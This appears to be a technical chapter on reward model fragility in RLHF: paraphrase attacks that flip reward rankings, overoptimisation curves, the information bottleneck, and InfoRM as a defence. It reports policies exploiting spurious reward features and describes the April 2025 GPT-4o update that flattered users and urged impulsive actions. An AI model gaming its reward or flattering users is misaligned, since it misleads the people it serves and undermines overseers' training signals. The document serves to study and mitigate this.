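*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines how often a reward model reverses a correct choice after changes that should not matter. In one test, the researchers found the five words or word pieces in each answer to which the score was most sensitive, and GPT-4o replaced them without changing the meaning. They repeated this until the reward model's choice flipped, up to 15 times. In the other test, they added a warning to the end of the better answer, such as a statement that it might be harmful, and an endorsement to the end of the worse one. They tried up to five pairs of these phrases.

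| Reward model | Test set | Ranked correctly at first | Of these, flipped by paraphrase | Of these, flipped by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Harmlessness | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | Harmlessness | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | Harmlessness | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Truthfulness | 28.4% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | Truthfulness | 28.4% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
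| Beaver-7B | Truthfulness | 14.4% | 60.0% | 99.4% |

On the harmlessness pairs, paraphrasing reduced the share that Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B ranked correctly from 61.9% to about 37%. The researchers searched for changes that would flip a choice, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary rewording does so. The truthfulness results also cover only the minority of pairs that the models originally ranked correctly.

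Some of the changes may matter to readers too. In one published example, an answer that gently describes alcohol as a way to calm down is rewritten to begin with "Wow" and call it the user's "go-to for unwinding." In a reply about heavy drinking, a reader might well rate the rewritten version lower. A false warning also makes a good answer somewhat worse. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that leading reward models are similarly fragile under a wider range of changes that should preserve the ranking. Some of those changes pushed accuracy well below chance.

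Results from a deliberate search are still relevant to reinforcement learning, which also searches for answers with high scores. Even rare errors matter if a policy can find and repeat them.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured how such a search affects quality, using a large reward model in place of human annotators. They tested both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

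The gold score rose and then fell with both methods. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two simple formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α mainly determines how quickly the gold score rises, and β determines how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, it would peak at 4 nats and disappear at 16. The reinforcement learning formula implies a slower decline, where the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

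Larger proxy models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, presumably because it started from better answers. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

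Random error in the proxy cannot easily account for the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. An extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, a gain in gold score of

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, each extra point on the proxy corresponds to half a point of gold, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues infer that the noise must have a different distribution or that some other kind of error is involved. A spurious feature could produce the fall if the policy kept adding it in ways that reduced quality, but the experiment does not identify the features the policy exploited.

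The design also cannot detect errors that both reward models share. If both overrate long answers, the gold score can keep rising even as the answers become too long for human readers.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model, degrade in a similar way as the policy moves further from its starting point.

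Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues tested their square-root-of-log rule on a larger version of the experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the researchers recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

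For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in the number of comparisons explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels, though the fit was looser. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or use human labels; they leave both to future work.

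Policies may exploit several features together. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes experiments by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which answers that exploited length and answers that exploited sycophancy occupied nearly the same regions of a reward model's internal representation. A detector trained on one kind also worked on the other. When the researchers optimised a policy to exploit only one, it also exploited the other more. Measuring length alone could therefore miss part of the effect, and a remedy aimed at one feature may strengthen another.

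### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case in a deployed assistant. On April 25, 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

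OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings sometimes favor more agreeable answers.

Changing the weights on two reward signals can make training encourage flattery, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 2 on user ratings. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. If they shift to 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the total by 0.2 points, and training starts to encourage it.

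OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and data freshness, and the company does not report how much each change contributed. Earlier the same week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The tests before launch did not catch the problem. The offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings and user preferences. If users reward agreeable answers, such a trial will favor the same answers as the new training signal did. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because the feedback from users was positive.

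## How does an information bottleneck decide what to keep?

An *information bottleneck* is a training objective that rewards a network for retaining information that predicts the label and penalizes it for all the information it retains about the input. It does not require a list of the features, such as sycophancy, that a reward model might wrongly learn.

### The objective

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed the idea as a way to compress signals such as speech. The standard theory of lossy compression requires an engineer to specify in advance how much each kind of distortion matters, and for speech nobody knows this exactly. Tishby and colleagues instead used a second variable, such as a transcript, to define what matters. Whatever in the sound helps predict the transcript is relevant, and the rest can be discarded.

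Let X be the input, Y the label, and S a representation that a network computes from X alone. The network should choose S to maximise

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S).

I(S; Y) is the information that S gives about the label. I(X; S) is the information that S gives about the input, whether or not it bears on the label, and β is the price of each unit. At β = 0 information is free, so S may as well be a complete copy of X. S can never tell more about the label than about the input, because it depends on the label only through the input. At β = 1 or more, information therefore costs at least as much as it can be worth, and a constant S that reveals nothing is optimal. (Tishby and colleagues attached β to the other term, so in their paper a large β means little compression.)

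In the earlier example, the answer with a bulleted list wins 80% of the time. If X is the pair of answers and S records which one has the list, S keeps 1 bit about X and gives 0.28 bits about the label. If the objective subtracts 0.3 for each bit kept about X, this record scores −0.02, which is worse than keeping nothing. A noisy record that is right only 90% of the time keeps 0.53 bits about X and gives 0.17 bits about the label, so it scores about 0.01. Recording something unrelated to the label, such as which answer has a semicolon, lowers the score whenever the penalty per bit is above zero.

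Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best representation. An input is most likely to receive a value of S whose label probabilities are close, in KL divergence, to the input's own. Two inputs with the same label probabilities therefore have the same probabilities of receiving each value of S, however much they differ otherwise. For example, if annotators would prefer the first answer 80% of the time in each of two pairs, in one pair for its courtesy and in the other for its length, the ideal bottleneck does not distinguish between the pairs.

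Changing β does not always adjust the compression gradually. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that if the input fully determines the label, a copy of the label is optimal at every β from 0 to 1. Human preferences are noisier, but if a dataset contains each pair only once, each pair has only one label, so the input does determine the label within the training set. The objective alone therefore does not rule out overfitting, because an encoder that could memorise the training set would satisfy it by storing one bit per pair, the annotator's choice, and would learn nothing about new pairs.

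### Replacing the two terms with bounds

Computing I(X; S) requires p(s), the probability of each value of S across all possible inputs. Computing I(S; Y) also requires p(y | s), the probability of each label given S, which is an average over every input that could have produced that S. Tishby and colleagues assumed a known joint distribution over finite sets, but nobody knows that distribution for texts or photographs. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) says that solving the problem for complicated distributions seems impossible, even numerically.

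*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on estimating mutual information from samples. If a method computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples, and is right with 99% confidence for every distribution, that bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats. With 100,000 samples, the limit is about 28 nats, or 40 bits, even if the true value is in the hundreds.

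*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced each term with a bound that a neural network can compute. Both bounds hold because KL divergence is never negative. This means that if outcomes come from a distribution p, the average of log p is at least as high as the average of log q for any other distribution q.

For the information about the label, start from the definition:

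I(S; Y) = H(Y) + average of log p(y | s).

Now replace the unknown p(y | s) with q(y | s), the prediction of a classifier that sees only S. The average can only fall or stay the same, so

I(S; Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y | s).

Training cannot change the entropy of the labels, H(Y), so maximising the bound means maximising the classifier's log-likelihood, which ordinary training already does. The bound gets tighter as the classifier's probabilities improve. In the example with the lists, a classifier that gives the answer with the list a 70% chance instead of 80% yields a bound of 0.24 bits, compared with the true value of 0.28.

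The information about the input is

I(X; S) = average of log p(s | x) − average of log p(s).

The encoder, the part of the network that produces S, defines p(s | x), so only p(s) is unknown. Replace it with a fixed distribution r(s), the *prior*. This lowers the average that the formula subtracts, or leaves it unchanged, and so

I(X; S) ≤ average of [log p(s | x) − log r(s)] = average of KL(p(s | x) ‖ r(s)).

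Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give the excess as KL(p(s) ‖ r(s)), so the bound is exact if the values of S, taken over all inputs, follow the prior. They note that upper bounds on mutual information are generally hard to obtain, but this one works because the conditional distribution is known.

Together, the bounds give a loss to minimise over the training examples:

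−log q(y | s) + β · KL(p(s | x) ‖ r(s)).

Alemi and colleagues named the method the *variational information bottleneck* (VIB), and InfoRM adapts it to preference pairs.

### What each coordinate costs

S is usually a vector of numbers, or coordinates. For each coordinate, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ (here a measure of spread, not the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry formula). The network then draws the coordinate at random from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, give the KL divergence in closed form. Each coordinate costs

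½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, this is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or about 0.82 nats (1.18 bits). The total penalty is the sum over all coordinates.

| μ | σ | Cost in nats | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| 10 | 1 | 50 | 72.1 |

A coordinate incurs no penalty when the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, because it then contains only noise. The penalty can exceed the information the coordinate carries. Suppose the encoder gives half of all inputs a mean of 1 and the other half a mean of −1, all with a spread of 0.5. The penalty is 1.18 bits for every input, although the coordinate can reveal at most 1 bit, namely which half the input belongs to. If the encoder gave every input a mean of 1, the penalty would be the same, but the coordinate would carry no information about the input.

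### Why noise limits the information

Making S short does not by itself limit how much information it holds, because a single number of unlimited precision could store a whole answer in its decimal places. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that in networks without noise, with common activation functions, I(X; S) equals the full entropy of the input for discrete inputs and is infinite for continuous ones. Neither value depends on the network's weights, so training cannot reduce it.

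Noise makes nearby values hard to tell apart. If two answers have means of 1 and 1.01 and a spread of 0.5, their values of S come from almost the same distribution, and the classifier cannot reliably distinguish them. The encoder could separate them by shrinking the noise or moving the means far apart, but the formula penalizes both, through −ln σ² and μ². The extra precision is worthwhile only where it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) describes compression in the same geometric terms, with the clouds of noise around different inputs overlapping more as mutual information falls.

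Alemi and colleagues plotted these clouds for a version with two coordinates. As β rose, the clouds grew relative to the distances between them until those of different classes overlapped, and past a critical value almost all information about the class disappeared. As β approached 0, the noise shrank and the network became nearly deterministic.

Training requires knowing how a small change in μ or σ would affect the loss, which is difficult to compute if the network simply draws S at random. The *reparameterization trick*, which Kingma and Welling describe, writes the draw as s = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a fixed standard normal distribution, so that backpropagation can compute the gradients for μ and σ as usual.

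### The 2016 results on generalization

Alemi and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The bottlenecked network misclassified 1.13% of the 10,000 test images, compared with 1.38% for the same kind of network without regularisation and 1.34% with *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. That is 25 fewer errors than the unregularised network made. Another group had already reported 1.17% with a different technique, and Alemi and colleagues did not claim that their method was the best regulariser.

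The best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the bound on I(X; S) was on the order of 10 to 100 bits. Above about 0.01, the error rose sharply as the information fell below the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. This should not happen under the exact objective. An image almost always determines its digit, so by the result of Kolchinsky and colleagues, the label should be worth keeping at nearly any β below 1. The approximate bounds or the training process must be responsible, so developers have to find a workable β by experiment.

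On ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the researchers trained small networks on features from an existing image classifier.

| Network | Information kept about each image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VIB, β = 0.01 | about 45 bits | 80.12% |
| VIB, β = 0 | over 10,000 bits | 78.87% |
| Without a bottleneck or noise | not reported | 78.75% |
| Original classifier | not reported | 80.4% |

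Discarding over 99% of the information improved accuracy by more than a percentage point compared with the similar networks, but accuracy remained below the original classifier's. Alemi and colleagues suspected they had trained the networks too briefly or with poor settings.

Later papers disagree about how much a bottleneck helps on new data. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a variational objective of this kind and cites a 2023 analysis as implying that a bottleneck can make networks generalize better. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) objects that VIB also discards informative secondary features, which limits generalization. Researchers separately dispute whether compression explains why ordinary networks generalize.

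### Resistance to adversarial inputs

An *adversarial input* is one that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network err. Alemi and colleagues expected a bottleneck to help because its noise should obscure small, idiosyncratic changes. They tested this by altering 30 ImageNet photographs to make networks label them "soccer ball". The attack always succeeded against the networks without a bottleneck, but only 17 times out of 30 against the bottlenecked one. The bottlenecked network also took changes almost seven times as large to fool as the comparable network without a bottleneck. Even so, it mislabeled all 30 altered photographs.

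Five years later, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, including Alemi, cast doubt on such results in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021). They reproduced large gains on MNIST under a simple attack that takes a single step along the gradient. But the largest changes they allowed were enough to turn every image a uniform gray, where no classifier should beat chance (10%), and the bottlenecked networks still did. The attack was evidently missing the most damaging changes. When the researchers used smaller changes but took many steps and restarted the attack from many random points, accuracy fell to zero.

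They concluded that *gradient obfuscation* had probably inflated the earlier results. The bottleneck had made the loss so uneven that gradients were a poor guide to the network's weaknesses, which were still there. A reward model would gain little from this kind of protection, because ordinary RLHF uses only the scores of the policy's answers, not the reward model's gradients with respect to the text.

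The re-test left open the possibility that bottlenecks help against attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Korshunova and colleagues tried the *conditional entropy bottleneck*, a variant that gives a tighter bound because its prior depends on the label. Under the strongest attacks, ordinary networks had zero accuracy, while some bottlenecked ones did significantly better, reaching 15.8% at best. The results varied widely with the random seed, and the researchers called them inconclusive.

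Korshunova and colleagues also built a toy problem that resembles a reward model's choice between quality and a spurious feature. The sign of one number always matched the label, and the sign of a second matched it 90% of the time. The first sign supplies the single bit that an ideal bottleneck needs, so the second number adds nothing. The trained VIB classifier used both anyway, and shifting the second number by 1 caused errors. They could not say whether the cause was the training algorithm, the approximate bounds, the competing terms of the objective or something else.

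## How is a bottleneck built into a reward model?

InfoRM is an ordinary reward model with a narrow, noisy layer just before the score. A standard reward model adds a single layer to the language model to output the score. Miao and colleagues instead divide InfoRM into an *encoder* and a *decoder*. The encoder compresses the prompt and answer into the latent representation S, a vector of 32 to 128 numbers. The decoder computes the score from S alone, so anything the encoder leaves out cannot affect the score.

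### The architecture

The encoder consists of the language model and one added linear layer. The language model processes the prompt and answer as a single text and produces a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for each token. In Llama 2 7B, the base model for the largest reward models in the 2024 paper, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The linear layer turns these into 256 numbers, a mean and a spread for each of 128 coordinates. The network then draws each coordinate from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, as in the variational information bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues. The decoder is a small multilayer network that maps the 128 coordinates to one score.

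The paper's pseudocode applies both parts to every token, then uses an undefined function to select the score. Reward models usually take the score at the last token, because only that hidden state depends on the whole answer.

The noise in each coordinate is independent of the noise in the others, which keeps the encoder's output small. Describing arbitrary correlations among the noise in 128 coordinates would take 8,256 numbers instead of 128. The means of different coordinates can still rise and fall together from one answer to the next, for example if two coordinates both follow the length of the answer.

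### The starting objective

The derivation in the paper's appendix begins with a slightly different objective from the ordinary information bottleneck:

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y).

Here X is a prompt with its two answers in random order, and Y is the label that identifies the preferred answer. The second term, a *conditional mutual information*, measures how much S reveals about the answers to someone who already knows the label. Miao and colleagues use it to measure information that is irrelevant to human preferences.

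The *chain rule* for mutual information connects this objective to the ordinary one. It splits the information that S gives about X and Y together in two ways:

I(S; X, Y) = I(S; X) + I(S; Y | X)

I(S; X, Y) = I(S; Y) + I(S; X | Y).

The encoder computes S from X without access to the label, so S tells someone who knows X nothing more about Y. This makes I(S; Y | X) zero. Setting the two lines equal then gives

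I(X; S | Y) = I(X; S) − I(S; Y),

and the starting objective becomes

(1 + β) · I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S).

Dividing the objective by 1 + β does not change which S is best, and it gives the ordinary bottleneck with a penalty weight of β / (1 + β), or about 0.091 when β is 0.1.

The rescaled penalty weight stays below 1 however large β is, because the conditional term does not penalize information about the label. In the earlier example, recording which answer has the bulleted list scored −0.02 at β = 0.3. The conditional objective penalizes only 0.72 of the record's 1 bit, which raises the score to 0.06.

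Instead of using this identity, the paper replaces I(X; S | Y) with I(X; S), which is never smaller, so the network trains on the ordinary objective with the full weight β. The replacement lowers the objective by β · I(S; Y). A label with two possible values carries at most 0.69 nats, so at β = 0.1 the difference is at most 0.07 nats.

### From mutual information to a trainable loss

InfoRM replaces both mutual informations with the variational bounds described earlier. For the information about the label, the bound needs a prediction of the label from S, and the Bradley–Terry formula supplies it. Let s₁ be the vector for the preferred answer, s₂ the vector for the rejected one and g the decoder. The log-probability of the annotator's choice is then

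log σ(g(s₁) − g(s₂)),

where σ is the logistic function. For the information about the input, the bound is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal prior. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(g(s₁) − g(s₂)) + β · (KL₁ + KL₂).

KL₁ and KL₂ are the penalties for the two answers, each summed over the coordinates using the formula given earlier. The bound on the label's information requires averaging over all possible noise, but InfoRM uses one noise sample per answer to save computation.

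Up to this point in the derivation, X is the whole pair and the loss contains one KL term. The appendix then replaces that term with two, one per answer, without justifying the step. The step is valid if S stands for both vectors together, because the encoder processes each answer separately, with independent noise, and the KL divergence between distributions with independent components is the sum of the components' divergences.

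Randomizing the order of the answers matters only for the theory. If the preferred answer always came first, Y would never vary, and no representation could contain information about it. In practice, developers can leave the preferred answer first, because both answers pass through the same encoder and decoder and the loss is the same in either order.

### One label for two answers

Each label compares two answers, but the encoder must process each answer separately because the policy's answers come without a second answer for comparison during reinforcement learning. The encoder must therefore grade each answer finely enough to compare it with any other answer. If it processed both answers together, it would need at most 1 bit to record which was better.

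Suppose answers come in eight equally common levels of quality. Ranking any two levels correctly takes 3 bits per answer, or 6 bits (4.2 nats) per pair. At β = 0.1, the penalty for this information is 0.42 nats. If annotators nearly always choose the better answer, keeping all eight levels improves the objective, because predicting the label can reduce the prediction loss by up to 0.69 nats. If even the best prediction is right only 73% of the time, the reduction is just 0.11 nats, and a coarser scale does better on the objective.

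The two answers also share a prompt, so their vectors may hold some of the same information, such as the topic. The sum of the two penalties counts this information twice. For the pair, I(X; S) equals the sum of the information each vector holds about its own prompt and answer, minus I(S₁; S₂), the information the vectors share. The loss is still a valid bound, but a looser one.

InfoRM's penalty should draw the average score for each prompt towards a common level during training. A standard reward model can add any constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt without changing its loss. In InfoRM that constant must pass through S, where it adds to the penalty. Suppose S has a single coordinate with a spread of 1, and the decoder outputs it unchanged. If two answers have means of 1 and −1, their scores differ by 2 and the total penalty is 1 nat. Means of 3 and 1 give the same gap, but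 the penalty rises to 5 nats. At β = 0.1, the higher scores add 0.4 to the loss without improving the prediction.

### A training step

The reward model repeats the following steps for each batch of 64 pairs.

1. Run the language model on each answer together with its prompt. The encoder does not receive the label.
2. Apply the linear layer to obtain a mean μ and a spread σ for every coordinate of each answer.
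3. Draw a fresh standard normal number ε for every coordinate and compute s = μ + σε.
4. Pass each vector through the decoder to obtain a score.
5. Compute the loss for each pair from the gap in scores and the two KL penalties, then average over the batch.
6. Compute the gradients and update the decoder, the linear layer and the language model.

The two letters to the professor can serve as an example, again with one coordinate and a decoder that outputs it unchanged. The courteous letter has a mean of 1, the rude one has a mean of −1, and both have a spread of 0.5. If the draws are 0.2 and −0.4, the scores are 1.1 and −1.2. The gap of 2.3 gives the annotator's choice a probability of 91% and a prediction loss of 0.10. Each letter has a KL penalty of 0.82 nats, so at β = 0.1 the penalties add 0.16 and the total loss is 0.26. Scoring both letters equally would give a loss of 0.69. At β = 1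 the same penalties would add 1.64, so equal scores would give a lower total loss.

The gradients show how the penalty removes information. In this example, the prediction loss pushes the courteous letter's mean upward with a strength of 0.09, which is one minus the predicted probability. The penalty pulls the mean back towards 0 with a strength of βμ, or 0.1, so the two nearly cancel and the mean hardly moves. If a coordinate instead recorded semicolons, and semicolons went with the preferred answer in only half of the pairs, the pushes from the prediction loss would tend to cancel over many batches, and the penalty's steady pull would bring the mean to 0. The penalty also pulls the spread towards 1, which would leave only noise in the coordinate.

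The formula in the paper's main text subtracts the penalty from the log-likelihood term and maximises the result, but the pseudocode adds the penalty to a term with the same name as the log-likelihood term. The two agree only if the pseudocode's term is the negative log-likelihood, so its sign is worth checking when implementing the method.

### Scoring a new answer

During reinforcement learning, the reward model encodes one answer, forms S, and passes S through the decoder. The score does not include the KL penalties.

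The published descriptions leave unclear whether S contains noise at this stage. The 2024 paper's reward formula includes ε, and its pseudocode uses the same undefined function to form S in training and scoring. The extension by Miao and colleagues omits ε when measuring how far the policy's answers have moved in the latent space, but keeps it in the reward formula.

With noise, the reward model would give the same answer a different score each time. For example, the courteous letter's score would vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without noise, S would equal the vector of means, so the letter would always score 1.

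This choice probably matters more for the stability of training than for reward hacking. With a linear decoder, the noise leaves the average score unchanged, so a policy that tries two types of answer many times can still learn which one scores higher, even if the difference is small. InfoRM's decoder is not linear, so noise could shift its average scores somewhat. Even so, any protection against a spurious feature has to come mainly from the encoder leaving that feature out of the means.

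### How much information the price allows

The loss limits how much information a trained InfoRM model can keep. If S is pure noise and the network scores all answers equally, the penalty is zero and the loss is 0.69 nats per pair. For any network with a lower loss, β times the average penalty must be less than 0.69 nats.

| β | Maximum average penalty per answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 bits |
| 0.01 | 50 bits |
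| 0.001 | 500 bits |

The ceiling falls further when the labels are hard to predict. If the prediction loss is 0.5 nats, the remaining 0.19 nats allow at most 1.4 bits per answer at β = 0.1. The penalty is an upper bound on the information, so S may hold even less. Most of the 128 coordinates must then be close to pure noise. For comparison, Alemi and colleagues' best bottlenecked ImageNet classifier kept about 45 bits per photograph.

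These figures assume that the implementation sums the penalty over the coordinates, as the formula requires. Some implementations of variational networks average it instead. With 128 coordinates, averaging would divide the effective β by 128, and the ceiling with β set to 0.1 would be 640 bits. Anyone comparing values of β between implementations needs to know whether each one sums or averages.

Miao and colleagues support the design with an earlier theorem about *generalization error*, the expected difference between the loss on new data and the loss on the training data. The theorem gives an upper limit on this error that shrinks as S holds less information about the input and as the number of training examples grows. The printed formula contains the square root of log I(X; S), which is undefined when S holds less than 1 nat of information about the input, so the formula cannot be right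 as printed for very strong compression. A looser version of the limit depends on the number of values S can take, which is infinite for a vector of continuous numbers. The theorem also assumes that new answers come from the same distribution as the training answers, so it offers no guarantee once reinforcement learning has changed the policy's answers.

### Settings and cost

In their 2024 experiments, Miao and colleagues trained reward models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model for one pass over the preference data to limit overfitting, with a learning rate of 0.000005. They chose β from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the number of coordinates from 32, 64 and 128. They report the best results with 128 coordinates and β = 0.1.

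Both were the largest values on their lists, so the lists alone don't show whether larger values would work better. In the extension, Miao and colleagues chose between 128 and 256 coordinates. They again recommend β = 0.1, arguing that a higher value could remove useful information.

The decoder reduces S to a single score, which one coordinate could in principle carry. Extra coordinates may make training easier or let the network combine several partial judgments of quality, but the loss does not require them. They are also useful for detecting reward hacking, because Miao and colleagues treat unusual vectors in the latent space as a sign of it.

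The 2024 paper describes InfoRM as a practical solution that requires no additional computation. This is nearly true for a single score. The added linear layer has about 1 million weights (4,096 × 256), roughly 0.015% of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the decoder is small. Drawing the noise and computing the penalties take little time compared with running the language model.

Choosing the settings takes more computation. To compare them, Miao and colleagues trained policies and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers were better before or after reinforcement learning. Each combination of settings needs a new reward model and a new policy, so testing all nine combinations on the 2024 lists would take nine reinforcement learning runs.

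Besides the penalty, InfoRM adds a narrow layer, random noise and a network after the noise to a standard reward model, and any of these might affect the results. Training the same architecture with β = 0 would help isolate the effect of the penalty, but neither paper includes 0 among the values from which it selects β.

### Related designs

Miao and colleagues describe their work as the first to connect the information bottleneck with RLHF. Their 2025 extension keeps the encoder, decoder and loss, but changes the reinforcement learning by adding a penalty when the policy's answers have vectors far from those of the SFT model's answers.

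Information theory can also guide corrections for particular biases. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li et al., 2026) presents one such method, DIR, and tests it on length, sycophancy and format. According to Li et al., DIR can handle biases with a nonlinear relation to the score. Developers must know which bias to target to use this kind of correction. InfoRM doesn't target particular biases, and its penalty is the same for a bit of information about an answer's correctness as for a bit about its length.

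## Which irrelevant features can compression remove, and what useful information can it lose?

An information bottleneck removes a feature if the penalty for encoding it outweighs the improvement in predicting the label, regardless of whether people care about the feature. This objective supports a narrower claim than Miao and colleagues' description of InfoRM as retaining only features that genuinely reflect human preferences. It should remove most features unrelated to the label, but it may keep features correlated with the label, such as length, and it does not train the reward model to drop features that drive annotators' choices, such as flattery. It can also remove features that people do care about if those features rarely decide a comparison.

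### The penalty depends on the amount of information

Mutual information does not depend on what a representation is about or how hard it was to compute. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, point out that randomly shuffling the inputs of a deterministic rule leaves the mutual information unchanged, so this measure alone cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one. The bottleneck penalty is therefore the same for one bit about which answer is longer, one bit about which is more correct, or one bit from an arbitrary lookup table. It does nothing to offset a network's tendency to rely on features that are easy to compute.

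The penalty also depends only on the information in S, regardless of which features the encoder used to compute it. If the encoder adds points for length to points for correctness and records only the total, length affects the score without having its own coordinate. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related objection that InfoRM and other earlier methods do not explicitly separate irrelevant factors from the rest of the representation.

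The examples below simplify the arithmetic by letting S describe a whole pair, whereas InfoRM encodes each answer separately.

### Chance patterns

In the earlier example, the answer with a semicolon won 60 of 100 pairs by chance. A complete record of which answer has the semicolon uses 1 bit per pair and provides 0.03 bits of information about the labels in the sample. A noisy record uses fewer bits but also provides less information about the labels. If answers with a given feature win a share p of their pairs, even the noisiest record of that feature is worth keeping only if β is below (2p − 1)², which is 0.04 for the semicolon.

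At β = 0.1, the bottleneck keeps a feature only if it wins or loses at least 66 of its 100 pairs. Of 1,000 independent irrelevant features, about 57 would win or lose at least 60 pairs by chance, but only about 2 would reach 66. The bottleneck therefore removes most of these features if the network processes them one at a time.

A network can also combine irrelevant features. With only 100 pairs, some weighted sum of 1,000 such features can almost certainly reproduce every label. Encoding that sum's prediction takes one bit and reduces the training loss by much more than the compression penalty it adds. This is the memorization problem described earlier. With 100,000 pairs, the best weighted sum of the same features would explain only about 1% of the variation in the labels by chance, and a penalty of 0.1 would remove it. Compression and a large dataset can therefore together remove these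 combinations without anyone having to identify the irrelevant features.

### Length and correctness

In the example of correctness and length, annotators choose the more correct answer in 90% of pairs, and the longer answer is the more correct one in 80%. Correctness gives 0.53 bits of information about the label, and length gives 0.17. The network's noisy estimate of correctness, which is right 70% of the time, gives only 0.08 bits.

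If the network could identify the more correct answer every time, length would not help it predict the annotators' choices, which depend only on correctness. Recording length would take another 0.72 bits, so the bottleneck removes it at any β above zero. But a standard reward model with unlimited data would also give length no weight, so in this case the bottleneck only speeds up or stabilizes training.

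The bottleneck makes more difference when the reading is imperfect. The table shows, in bits, the information about the label minus 0.1 times the information kept about the pair. The last two columns show how many points the best-fitting reward model gives an answer for being longer, first without a bottleneck and then with the best of the three records.

| Accuracy of reading | Record reading only | Record length only | Record both | Points for length, no bottleneck | Points for length, β = 0.1 |
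|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

When the reading is 90% accurate, the bottleneck removes length, as its supporters hope, because length adds only 0.04 bits to the reading and takes 0.83 bits to encode. A standard reward model still gives length 0.67 points because length helps it predict labels.

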